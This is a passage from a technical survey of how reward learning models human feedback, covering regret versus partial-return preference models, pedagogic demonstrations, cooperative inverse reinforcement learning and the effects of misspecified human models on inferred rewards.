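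When each segment is a single response to the same prompt, and the bonus is for staying close to the starting model, the regret model gives the formula behind direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut for training chatbots. The method is therefore consistent with the regret model as well as with the original reward-based derivation.

The drawback is that the engineer has a policy but no separate account of what the person wants, and so nothing to plan with if the environment changes. If people actually judged by immediate reward, the learned policy will also be short-sighted.

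### Two readings of a chatbot's reward model

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to the training of language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Developers assumed that people compare responses by partial return, then trained the model to maximise the score of each response, ignoring anything that happened later in the conversation. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Knox and colleagues find this choice hard to justify for a system that holds conversations. Comparisons of single responses can't justify it either, because under partial return they contain no information about the discount factor.

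The regret model makes the assumption unnecessary. If people judge each response by its optimal advantage, the score already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so maximising it one response at a time is correct whatever the discount factor. The developers can run the same code and need only interpret the score differently.

The previous section ended with the example of a user who has a vague problem. Suppose a guess is worth 2 points immediately and at most 1 more later, while a clarifying question is worth nothing at first but allows 5 points later. The question is the better choice, by 5 points to 3. People who judge by regret will tend to choose it, so the reward model will score it 2 points higher and the chatbot will learn to ask. If people judge only the immediate result, they will tend to choose the guess, and the same training will teach the chatbot to guess.

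The interpretation matters more if developers want to train on whole conversations. If the scores are rewards, the chatbot should plan ahead to maximize their total over several turns. If they are advantages, the annotators' judgments already account for later turns, and adding the scores up brings back the problem with loops. A chatbot whose typical response scores above 0 could then increase its total by prolonging the conversation, and one whose typical response scores below 0 could do so by cutting it short. This can't happen when each response is a separate task, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which response is best.

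The regret interpretation also requires a strong assumption about annotators. To judge a response by its optimal advantage, they would have to know how well the conversation could go afterwards, and that depends on a user they have never met.

### Getting people to follow the model

Instead of looking for a model that fits people, engineers could ask people to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game by targeting partial return in some groups and regret in others:

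| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (target group / control) | Shift towards the target | Learned reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the score or regret of each segment | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Taught people to calculate it | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
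| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant | Better |

The first method was only a proof of concept, because displaying a segment's regret requires already knowing the reward function. Participants saw the figures but were not told to use them.

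In the second, people learned to work out a segment's partial return or regret, studied an example and practised with feedback. Training for partial return changed people's answers as intended but made the learned reward functions worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's identifiability problems, which would mean that people can follow the model more closely and still give the learner less useful information.

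In the third experiment, people trained in the delivery game and then answered questions about a spaceship trying to reach Earth, with different rewards. Training for partial return carried over, but training for regret didn't. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, so the researchers suspect fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, since the control group already followed regret fairly closely. Even after training, the partial return group followed partial return less closely than the control group followed regret.

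In the last experiment, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect. Together with the tunnel experiment described earlier, this suggests that rewording a question is an easy but unreliable way to control how people judge.

The results for small groups need some caution. The significance tests compare individual answers, about 450 or 500 per group, but only 9 or 10 people in each group gave them, so the p-values understate the true uncertainty. In the teaching experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, which makes the groups harder to compare. They judged the learned reward functions by looking at performance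 curves, without a significance test. One set of reward functions improved even though the answers it was learned from hadn't shifted towards the target, which may be chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better reward functions, but their own results include the exception shown in the table.

### Do these methods change what people want?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train people to answer in a certain way, but say they leave the person's reward function alone and change only how the person uses it to compare segments. This is their reply to the objection that an engineer who does this learns about the training and not about people's preferences.

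A passenger comparing two taxi rides may find one more pleasant but think the other driver made better decisions. Neither judgment misrepresents her preferences, but the learner needs to know which one she was giving. An open question such as "Which do you prefer?" leaves her to decide what to judge, and different people may decide differently.

There is also no neutral way to ask people what they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that such answers are closer to survey responses than to measurements of a stable underlying preference. But this also weakens their own defence that training people to answer differently does not change what they prefer, because that defence assumes a stable preference exists.

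The experiments can't resolve this. The researchers supplied the reward function, so they could check whether people's answers revealed it more accurately after the training. They also considered whether the training had just taught people the rewards better, and argued from their wider results that it hadn't. Outside the laboratory, this check isn't possible. Participants in the spaceship game learned the value of everything before they compared any segments, but a person teaching a robot to tidy her home has no list of values to consult. If an engineer gave her one, she might start to use it instead of her own values.

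As a safeguard, an engineer could ask some people the question they were trained to answer and others an open one, then investigate the pairs where the two groups disagree. If the trained group ignores something that the others mention when explaining their choices, the training has probably removed part of what the engineer wanted to learn.

### What is missing for text

People did not compare pieces of text in any of these experiments. The human evidence for regret comes from tasks involving vans and spaceships, and its extension to chatbots is an argument about how to interpret an existing method.

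The success of chatbots doesn't show whether people's preferences reflect partial return or regret. Developers who assumed either model would run the same training on single responses and get the same chatbot. Better performance after training shows that the scores are useful, whichever model is right. The comparisons themselves don't settle the question either, because both models predict the same preferences between single responses that end the conversation.

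A direct test would have to use excerpts from longer conversations. For example, in one excerpt the assistant could start with a confused and angry user and calm him down, while in another it gives three pleasant answers and then advice that will soon cause trouble. The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the second excerpt, as it predicted they would prefer the car that hadn't yet hit the wall, while the regret model predicts they will prefer the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noted in 2026 that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely used such multi-turn comparisons in training. Researchers would also need a substitute for optimal values, which nobody can calculate for a conversation. They could ask a separate group of people to estimate, at the start and end of each excerpt, how well the conversation might still turn out, and then check whether those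 estimates predict the choices better than ratings of the individual replies do.

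## Demonstrations meant to teach

The preference models so far describe a person who judges what she is shown. A person who demonstrates a task decides what the learner sees. If she knows it is learning from her, she may choose her actions partly for what they convey. A cook making her own dinner quickly washes her hands after touching raw chicken. If a novice is watching, she may wash them slowly and in plain view so that he learns to keep raw meat away from other food.

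*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes doing a task from showing someone how to do it. A literal demonstrator simply does the task well, while a pedagogic one picks behaviour that will inform an observer. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that all demonstrators are literal.

### How a teacher chooses what to show

Someone teaching the idea of even numbers does better with the examples 2, 18 and 202 than with 2, 2 and 2. Both sets fit the idea, but the second also fits "the number 2". Ho and colleagues apply the same principle to demonstrations, in three steps:

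1. For each candidate reward function, they use the Boltzmann formula to calculate how likely a literal demonstrator would be to produce each possible demonstration.
2. They use Bayes' rule to calculate what a literal learner would believe after seeing each one.
3. The teacher chooses a demonstration with probability proportional to (the learner's resulting belief in the true reward function)^α.

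If α is 0, the teacher chooses at random. As α grows, she comes closer to always giving the most informative demonstration.

In the earlier grid example, moving up from the centre raised the learner's belief in the true goal, the top right corner, to 88 per cent, while the belief stayed at 50 per cent after a move right. A literal demonstrator is equally likely to make either move. A teacher who makes only one move chooses up 1.8 times as often as right if α = 1, and 17 times as often if α = 5.

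By the same formula, the teacher is as likely to move left, away from the goal, as right, because both moves leave the learner's belief at 50 per cent. The formula scores moves only by how much they inform the learner, so it takes no account of any penalty for extra moves. To exclude absurd demonstrations, Ho and colleagues set a maximum length and consider only those that a literal demonstrator would produce with at least some minimum probability. When the penalty for extra moves is small, the model still predicts some odd behaviour, such as looping back to repeat an informative move.

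Two experiments with online workers tested the model. In the first, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group, the teachers, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. The partner wasn't told where the goal was. For two of the goals, the model predicted that teachers would approach from a particular side. Out of three attempts at each goal, the teachers did this 1.82 times on average and the other group 1.05 times (p < 0.001). The teachers also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

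In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct 2 points per visit, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe. The researchers told the teaching group that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well as their own. They visited a wider mix of colours and spent more of their time on coloured tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group, but earned about as many points.

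A learner that assumes Boltzmann errors would have to treat the loops as random mistakes. Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the literal model behave more randomly, but the pedagogic model still fitted the teaching group better. Still, a standard learner recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teaching group than from the other group, although it assumed that neither group was teaching.

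### When the learner misjudges the demonstrator

A literal learner assumes the demonstrator is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes she is teaching. Many researchers call the pedagogic learner "pragmatic", by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose certain words. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when either learner is wrong about the demonstrator.

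In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. Suppose that the two routes are equally long and that the robot starts with even odds. If grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator takes the pavement half the time. If grass is forbidden, she always takes it. After seeing her on the pavement, a literal learner therefore gives "grass allowed" a probability of

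(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

A pedagogic demonstrator would always walk on the grass if she could, to show that it was allowed. A pedagogic learner that sees someone on the pavement therefore gives "grass allowed" a probability of 0. If the person was literal and just happened to take the pavement when grass was allowed, the learner is certain of something false. Later demonstrations can't correct the error, because a probability of 0 stays at 0 under Bayes' rule.

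The opposite mistake does less harm. If a pedagogic demonstrator takes the pavement, a literal learner assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed, when it should assign 0. The learner is underconfident but still correctly considers grass more likely to be forbidden than allowed. The table compares all four pairings, assuming that grass is allowed half the time. The error is the squared difference between the learner's probability that grass is allowed and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if forbidden).

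| Demonstrator | Learner | Best guess correct | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 100% | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 100% | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 75% | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 75% | 0.25 |

### A ranking that holds for any task

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always come in this order, although neighbours can tie. They treat learning as a game in which the human and the learner share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the learner's inference or the reward its later behaviour earns. Write U(human, learner) for that payoff. The proof has three steps:

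1. U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pedagogic learner is the best possible learner for a pedagogic human.
2. U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal human does.
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), because the literal learner is the best possible learner for a literal human.

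Steps 2 and 3 imply that a literal learner with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a literal human: U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The proof assumes much more about the learner than about the human. Each learner must make a best response, meaning that no other learner could earn a higher payoff with the kind of human it assumes. It therefore needs an exact model of that human, including her errors. The human only has to make an improving response, meaning that her teaching must not leave the literal learner worse off than ordinary behaviour would. She can be far from the best teacher, but step 2 fails if her teaching confuses the learner, which might, for example, take her loops to mean that she likes certain tiles.

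The theorem compares two mismatches that involve different humans, but an engineer can choose only the learner. The learner that matches how people actually behave is always at least as good as the other. The ranking does show that the literal learner has the better worst case, but which learner is better on average depends on how many people are pedagogic. In the grass example, the pedagogic learner has the lower average error if more than 60 per cent are. An engineer who knew the proportion could do better than either by building it into the learner. If 60 per cent of people were pedagogic, such a learner would give "grass allowed" a probability of 1/6 after seeing someone on the pavement.

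### Learning from people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then tried both learners on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 participants in the coloured-tile experiment. Each learner started with equal belief in the eight reward functions and guessed the most probable one after the demonstration. The pedagogic learner assumed that people weigh points against teaching, which it modelled by adding a bonus at every step for raising a literal learner's belief in the true reward function. Milli and Dragan took the model's settings from a 2018 follow-up study that had chosen them to match these same demonstrations, so the test favoured the pedagogic learner.

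The theorem's main prediction held: the literal learner was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the pedagogic learner was with people who were just doing the task. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic learner should do at least as well as the literal one when people are teaching, but the literal learner did slightly better there, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic learner did better, as expected, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

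One possible explanation is that some people in the teaching group didn't teach. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70.0 per cent of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

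People may also switch between teaching and doing from one action to the next. Assuming that people followed the pedagogic model for half of their actions gave the best fit for the group as a whole. When every simulated person had this same mixture, the pedagogic learner was 97 per cent accurate. When each simulated person instead had the mixture that best fitted a real participant, accuracy again fell to 90 per cent, so variation between people reduced accuracy more than the average amount of literal behaviour did.

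This explanation can't account for the results on its own, because at 90 per cent the pedagogic learner would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also differ from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify, and the literal learner coped better with those differences. Milli and Dragan consider this the stronger reason to prefer the literal learner.

The evidence comes from one small game, and the participants believed they were teaching another person. People may teach a robot differently, especially if they have seen it misinterpret them before. The result is still a warning for anyone building a pedagogic learner. This learner used a model designed for the task and fitted to the same people, yet treating them as teachers did not improve its performance.

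### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

Giving the pedagogic learner a better model of the human did not make its guesses more accurate. Milli and Dragan gave it a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either model alone, even when one of them had a weight of only 1 per cent. The mixture probably predicted better because a pure model treats some real actions as almost impossible, and a small share of the other model prevents that.

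They use nine invented observations to show how a model can predict behaviour better and infer goals worse. In kitchen terms, suppose that a robot watches what people reach for first and has to infer whether they want tea or coffee:

| What the person wanted | Reached for the tea tin | Reached for the kettle | Reached for the coffee jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 times | 1 time | never |
| Coffee | never | 2 times | 4 times |

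Two models predict that tea drinkers reach for the tin with probability 2/3 and the kettle with probability 1/3. For coffee drinkers, Model 1 gives the kettle 1/3 and the jar 2/3, which matches the observations exactly. Model 2 incorrectly reverses these two probabilities.

The product of the probabilities a model gives to the nine actions measures how well it predicts them. This product is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for model 2, so the actions are four times as probable under model 1.

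Each model's inference score is the product of the probabilities it gives to what people actually wanted, using Bayes' rule with even prior odds. Under both models, reaching for the tin or the jar reveals the drink with certainty, so only the three people who reached for the kettle affect the comparison. One of them wanted tea and two wanted coffee. Under model 1, someone who reaches for the kettle is equally likely to want either drink, so the score is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, that person is twice as likely to want coffee as tea, so the score is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or 0.148. Model 2 is therefore better at inferring what people want, even though it is the worse predictor. Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3 instead of 2, which would make the score 0.099 and reverse the result, but their conclusion is correct.

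The example relies on the robot assuming that tea and coffee are equally popular, although six of the nine people wanted coffee. Model 2's mistake happens to compensate for this mismatch. If the robot started with the true proportions, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128.

The same thing can happen with a correct prior, because much of what makes behaviour predictable has nothing to do with the goal. Suppose that people want to visit the museum or the park equally often, and that 90 per cent of them walk fast wherever they are going. At a junction, 60 per cent of museum visitors and 40 per cent of park visitors turn left. One model has the correct probabilities for walking speed but treats left and right turns as equally likely for everyone. Another has the correct probabilities for turns but treats fast and slow walking as equally likely. The first gives people's actual behaviour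 a typical probability of 36 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the second, but only the second can be used to infer where people are going.

An engineer could instead choose the model that infers goals best. This requires examples where the person's goal is already known, and the model is harder to fit because each calculation involves every reward function the person might have had. Similarly, in the previous section's delivery game, the freely weighted model predicted people's answers best, but the regret model led to reward functions that were at least as good.

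### The case for pedagogic learners

The argument for expecting people to teach comes from a game introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot tries to earn reward for the human rather than copy her desires. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should help her get coffee without wanting any itself. A robot that knows more about the reward function earns more for both, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

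"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that doing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it. In its example, a human first makes two office supplies in any combination of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If she makes two staples, the most valuable choice on her own turn, she earns 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, but not how slight the preference is, and makes 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she earns 0.02 less on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51.

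A literal robot and a pedagogic one would make the same supplies in this example, so the whole gain comes from the human's teaching. The main simulation also shows a benefit from human teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared efficient demonstrations with instructive ones for 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding area of a grid and stayed there, while an instructive one visited other rewarding areas too. The learner did significantly better with the instructive demonstrations, even though it assumed the demonstrators were literal. It was easiest to teach when it expected a moderate amount of error. A learner that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that shared a best path.

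A simulated kitchen shows more clearly how a learner benefits from expecting to be taught. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a human who wants soup while her robot helper believes she wants salad. She waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic robot infers that she would have added it if she wanted salad, and revises its belief. A literal robot assumes she acts as though it already knew the recipe, and doesn't learn enough from the same pause to work out what she wants.

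The difficulty is that the best action for the human depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses her actions. Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of strategies in which each fits the other. The human follows the Boltzmann formula, but the value of an action includes its effect on the robot's beliefs. The robot updates its beliefs on the assumption that she chooses in this way. With four possible recipes, the simulated pairs cooked the right meal this often:

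| How reliable the human is | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports another set of simulations, in which an artificial learner's score was its accuracy in inferring goals multiplied by its accuracy in reaching them. With 100 demonstrations per goal, literal pairs scored 0.15 and pedagogic pairs scored 0.62.

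These comparisons change the human and the robot together, so they never test a robot with a simulated human who departs from the model it assumes. There can also be more than one convention that works. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for red would work just as well if the robot expected it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but a robot that has calculated a different one would misread them every time.

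Such strategies are also hard to compute. Early methods had to consider every way in which the human might match actions to goals. With five actions and ten possible recipes, there are 5¹⁰ ways, or nearly 10 million, at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the need to consider them all. Because the human knows everything relevant, the algorithm can work out her response to any plan the robot might follow directly. The algorithm also allows for human error, as long as her choices depend on the values of her actions. But in most settings, the problem is still too hard for a robot to solve in real time.

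### When one move is enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of tasks in which the robot can quickly calculate the best strategy and learn the goal from a single action. In the paper's example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one more, followed by the robot. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

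Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20 per cent. She puts her block at the side. A literal human building the second shape would also put it there half the time, so a literal robot's belief in the first shape rises to at most 33 per cent, and it puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have become certain that she wanted the second shape. Neither move gets her the shape she wants, however rational the robot takes her to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible because nothing the human can do in time will correct it.

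A pedagogic robot treats a block at the side as a signal for the first shape and a block on top as a signal for the second. It derives this convention by imagining a human who expects a literal robot to slip occasionally, that is, to act against its belief. At β = 1, the literal robot slips 34 per cent of the time after a block at the side, which leaves it unsure, and 12 per cent of the time after a block on top, which makes it certain. The human therefore puts her block at the side if she wants the first shape, which the robot would build only by slipping, and on top if she wants the second, which it would build unless it slipped.

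This single round of reasoning provably gives the best possible strategy for the whole task if two conditions hold. First, no two goals can share a best signal. Second, signalling must not reduce the pair's reward below what they would get if the robot had known the goal from the start. Computing the strategy is as efficient as planning with a known goal.

The theorem also assumes perfectly rational players. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the human has less reason to choose one signal over the other. At β = 10, the robot makes a mistake about 0.13 per cent of the time after a block at the side, and choosing the right signal gains her about 0.0025 points on a task worth 2. A perfectly rational human would still choose the right signal for that gain, but a real one would need to be told the convention or find it obvious. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that the convention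 could become obvious because a block at the side is the only useful move for the first shape.

One reply to Milli and Dragan is that a pedagogic robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But it also responds to actions that weren't meant as signals. A literal human, who isn't trying to teach, will put her block at the side half the time when she wants the second shape, and the pedagogic robot will then confidently build the first. If people want the first shape 20 per cent of the time, as the robot expects, the pedagogic robot builds the right shape every time with people who teach and 60 per cent of the time with people who don't. The literal robot is right 80 per cent of the time with either group.

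These figures follow the 2019 ranking exactly, and the pedagogic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people teach. The argument about control is stronger when people can learn from experience. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pedagogic robot can learn the convention and use it next time, but no move will get the first shape from the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by calculation, so it is still unknown whether people would learn the convention.

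### Do people teach through comparisons?

Most reward models learn from comparisons, so it matters whether people also choose answers for their effect on the learner. There is good evidence that they do so with other kinds of feedback:

- **Praise and criticism.** In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), researchers asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal. The dog behaved badly, passably or well in two episodes and then passably in the third. Feedback on the third episode tended to be positive if the dog had been bad before, and negative otherwise. People were rewarding improvement, so the same behaviour earned different feedback.
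- **Accepting or rejecting offers.** Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, asked people to accept or reject proposed splits of a sum of money. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants. Those who believed they were training an AI system held out more often for a fair share, even at a cost to themselves, and continued to do so after the training had ended.
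- **Using a music player.** *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that people engaged more with a music player when the researchers told them that their behaviour would shape later recommendations. The pattern in their listening times was consistent with people exaggerating the difference between songs they wanted more of and songs they didn't.

None of these studies asked people to compare two segments or two responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, and training changed people's answers, but the training told them what to judge. The results show that people can follow an instruction, without showing that they teach unprompted. There is little direct evidence that people answer comparisons strategically.

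A single comparison leaves less room for teaching than a demonstration does, because the person can't choose the options and picking the one she prefers is usually the most informative answer she can give. She might still answer strategically, for example by picking a slightly worse response that admits uncertainty, to discourage a chatbot from making things up. The learner would then overestimate how good that response was.

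She might also answer more consistently than she otherwise would. Suppose response A is slightly better than B, and she would choose A 60 per cent of the time if she were judging casually. A Bradley-Terry learner would correctly infer a reward gap of about 0.4. If she is trying to teach the learner that A is better, she might choose A 95 per cent of the time, and the learner would infer a gap of about 2.9. It would rank the two responses correctly but overestimate the strength of her preference about sevenfold.

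## How much errors in the model of the person matter

No preference model describes people exactly, so every learner makes some error about how they choose. Some errors are nearly harmless. Suppose a person follows the Bradley-Terry model but is twice as consistent as the learner assumes. The learner will account for her consistency by making every reward gap twice as large as it should be. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, so an agent that maximises them will still do what she wants. (For a chatbot it makes some difference, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.)

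Now suppose that annotators favour familiar-looking answers, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing one. An unfamiliar-looking answer that is better by 1 point should win 73 per cent of the time. With this bias, its log-odds are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it wins only 38 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores the familiar-looking answer half a point higher. More comparisons will only make this wrong estimate more precise. As Xing (2026) shows in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the choices exactly in both cases, so the fit doesn't reveal either error.

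### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the error

An engineer might hope to learn a person's biases and her reward function from the same behaviour. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions. They call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. Their argument has three premises:

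1. **Behaviour reveals only the combination of planner and reward.** The learner sees what the planner does with the reward function, and never sees either one separately.
2. **Opposite combinations fit equally well.** Suppose someone in the three-by-three grid always walks straight to the top right corner. She may want to be there and plan well. She may want to avoid the corner and plan as badly as possible. Or she may want nothing at all and simply have a habit of walking there. All three explanations predict every step she takes.
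3. **Simplicity doesn't select the right one.** The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so it is hardly more complicated. The third may be simpler than the truth. A real person's planner includes all her biases, whereas the habit requires only a description of what she does. The true explanation must also reproduce what she does, so it can't be much shorter than that description.

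According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation will always have degenerate solutions available. Some of these are dangerous. For example, a robot that accepted the second explanation would try to keep the person out of the corner.

One reply is that people understand each other well enough in daily life, so a few modest assumptions about them must be enough. If people usually do what is best by their own standards, the second explanation is ruled out. If the same planner has to explain what a person does when her goals change, the third is also hard to defend. If she learns that a prize has moved to the bottom left corner, she will go there, whatever her habits. But this test requires the learner to know what she wants on at least some occasions.

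The assumptions also have to hold when the bias affects annotators' choices. Annotators who favour familiar-looking answers may usually pick the better answer when both look equally familiar. An engineer who assumes that this is also true when one answer looks more familiar will mistake the bias for a preference.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how accurate a learner's model of a person must be. The learner has unlimited demonstrations and finds a reward function that would produce the person's behaviour if its model were correct, but the person actually follows a different model. They count this mismatch as tolerable if the learned reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalence means either that the two functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly,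 that they rank all policies in the same order.

The comparison covers three models of how people act. The first assumes that people always act optimally, and the second is Boltzmann rationality. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a weighted bonus for acting randomly.

| Model the learner assumes | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
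|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even without a mistake |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight only |

An example shows why the Boltzmann model has two different entries. Three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0 points to a person who takes them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the formula predicts 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. The learner can match the person's real frequencies by giving the actions values of 0.92, 0.41 and 0. These values are wrong, but the learner still identifies the best action, because the most frequent action always gets the highest value and this person takes the best action most often.

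The gaps between the learned values are wrong, though. She would rather have the second action, worth 2 points, for certain than a coin toss between the first and third, worth 1.5 on average. Under the learned values, the toss is worth more, 0.46 compared with 0.41.

This makes the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann precise. To recover the optimal policies, it is enough to assume that in every state a person takes the best actions more often than any others. This assumption is much weaker than the full Boltzmann formula, but a consistent bias can still make it false, as people's bias towards familiar answers does.

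### When a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward

In these theorems, a learned reward function is either right or wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had already studied degrees of error in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the model of the person by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between her real and predicted action probabilities, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the learned and true parameters, such as the feature weights.

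The paper's first theorem applies to tasks where actions vary continuously. For any dataset and any assumed model of the person, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet causes the learner's squared reward error to exceed half of the largest possible value.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with an action that can be any number between 0 and 1, like the setting of a dial. Some people like low settings and others like high ones. Suppose that those who like the very lowest settings are also a billion times as likely as the Boltzmann formula predicts to choose a setting in a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is a trillionth of the dial wide, they choose a setting in it less than once in a thousand tries, so the formula describes them almost perfectly. But if a learner that uses the formula is given a single demonstration and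 it falls in the window, the learner will infer that the person likes high settings, whereas a learner that accounted for the unusual behavior would infer that the person likes low ones.

Hong and colleagues consider this kind of person unlikely in practice, because the bias has to sit on exactly the actions that the learner happens to see. Their second theorem excludes such cases and gives a bound:

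expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average model error.

The average covers the states the person visits. The theorem has two conditions. First, a learner with the correct model must find a single best-fitting reward function. Second, the person's real behaviour and the assumed model must both be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a parameter, bends downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make her switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

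The size of c determines whether the bound is useful. For one choice between two options under the Bradley-Terry model, c is about 0.2 if the reward gap can't exceed 1 point, and 0.0066 if it can be as large as 5. If the person's choice rule is at least as curved, a model error of 0.01 means the squared reward error is at most 0.1 in the first case and 3 in the second. The guarantee is therefore weaker for people whose choices can be very consistent. Because the bound is on the squared error, reducing the model error to a quarter only halves the bound on the reward error itself.

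The pull towards familiar answers is a large error by this measure. Changing a choice probability from 73 to 38 per cent gives a divergence of 0.27, so even with c at 0.2, the theorem's upper bound on the error in the learned gap is 1.7 points. The actual error is 1.5 points, which is enough to reverse a gap of 1.

Hong and colleagues also derive bounds on the model error for people who discount the future too heavily or misjudge the effects of their actions. These bounds can be far too loose to be useful to an engineer. For example, with four actions, rewards of up to 1 point, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, the bound on the divergence is 640.

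### Tests with simulated and real people

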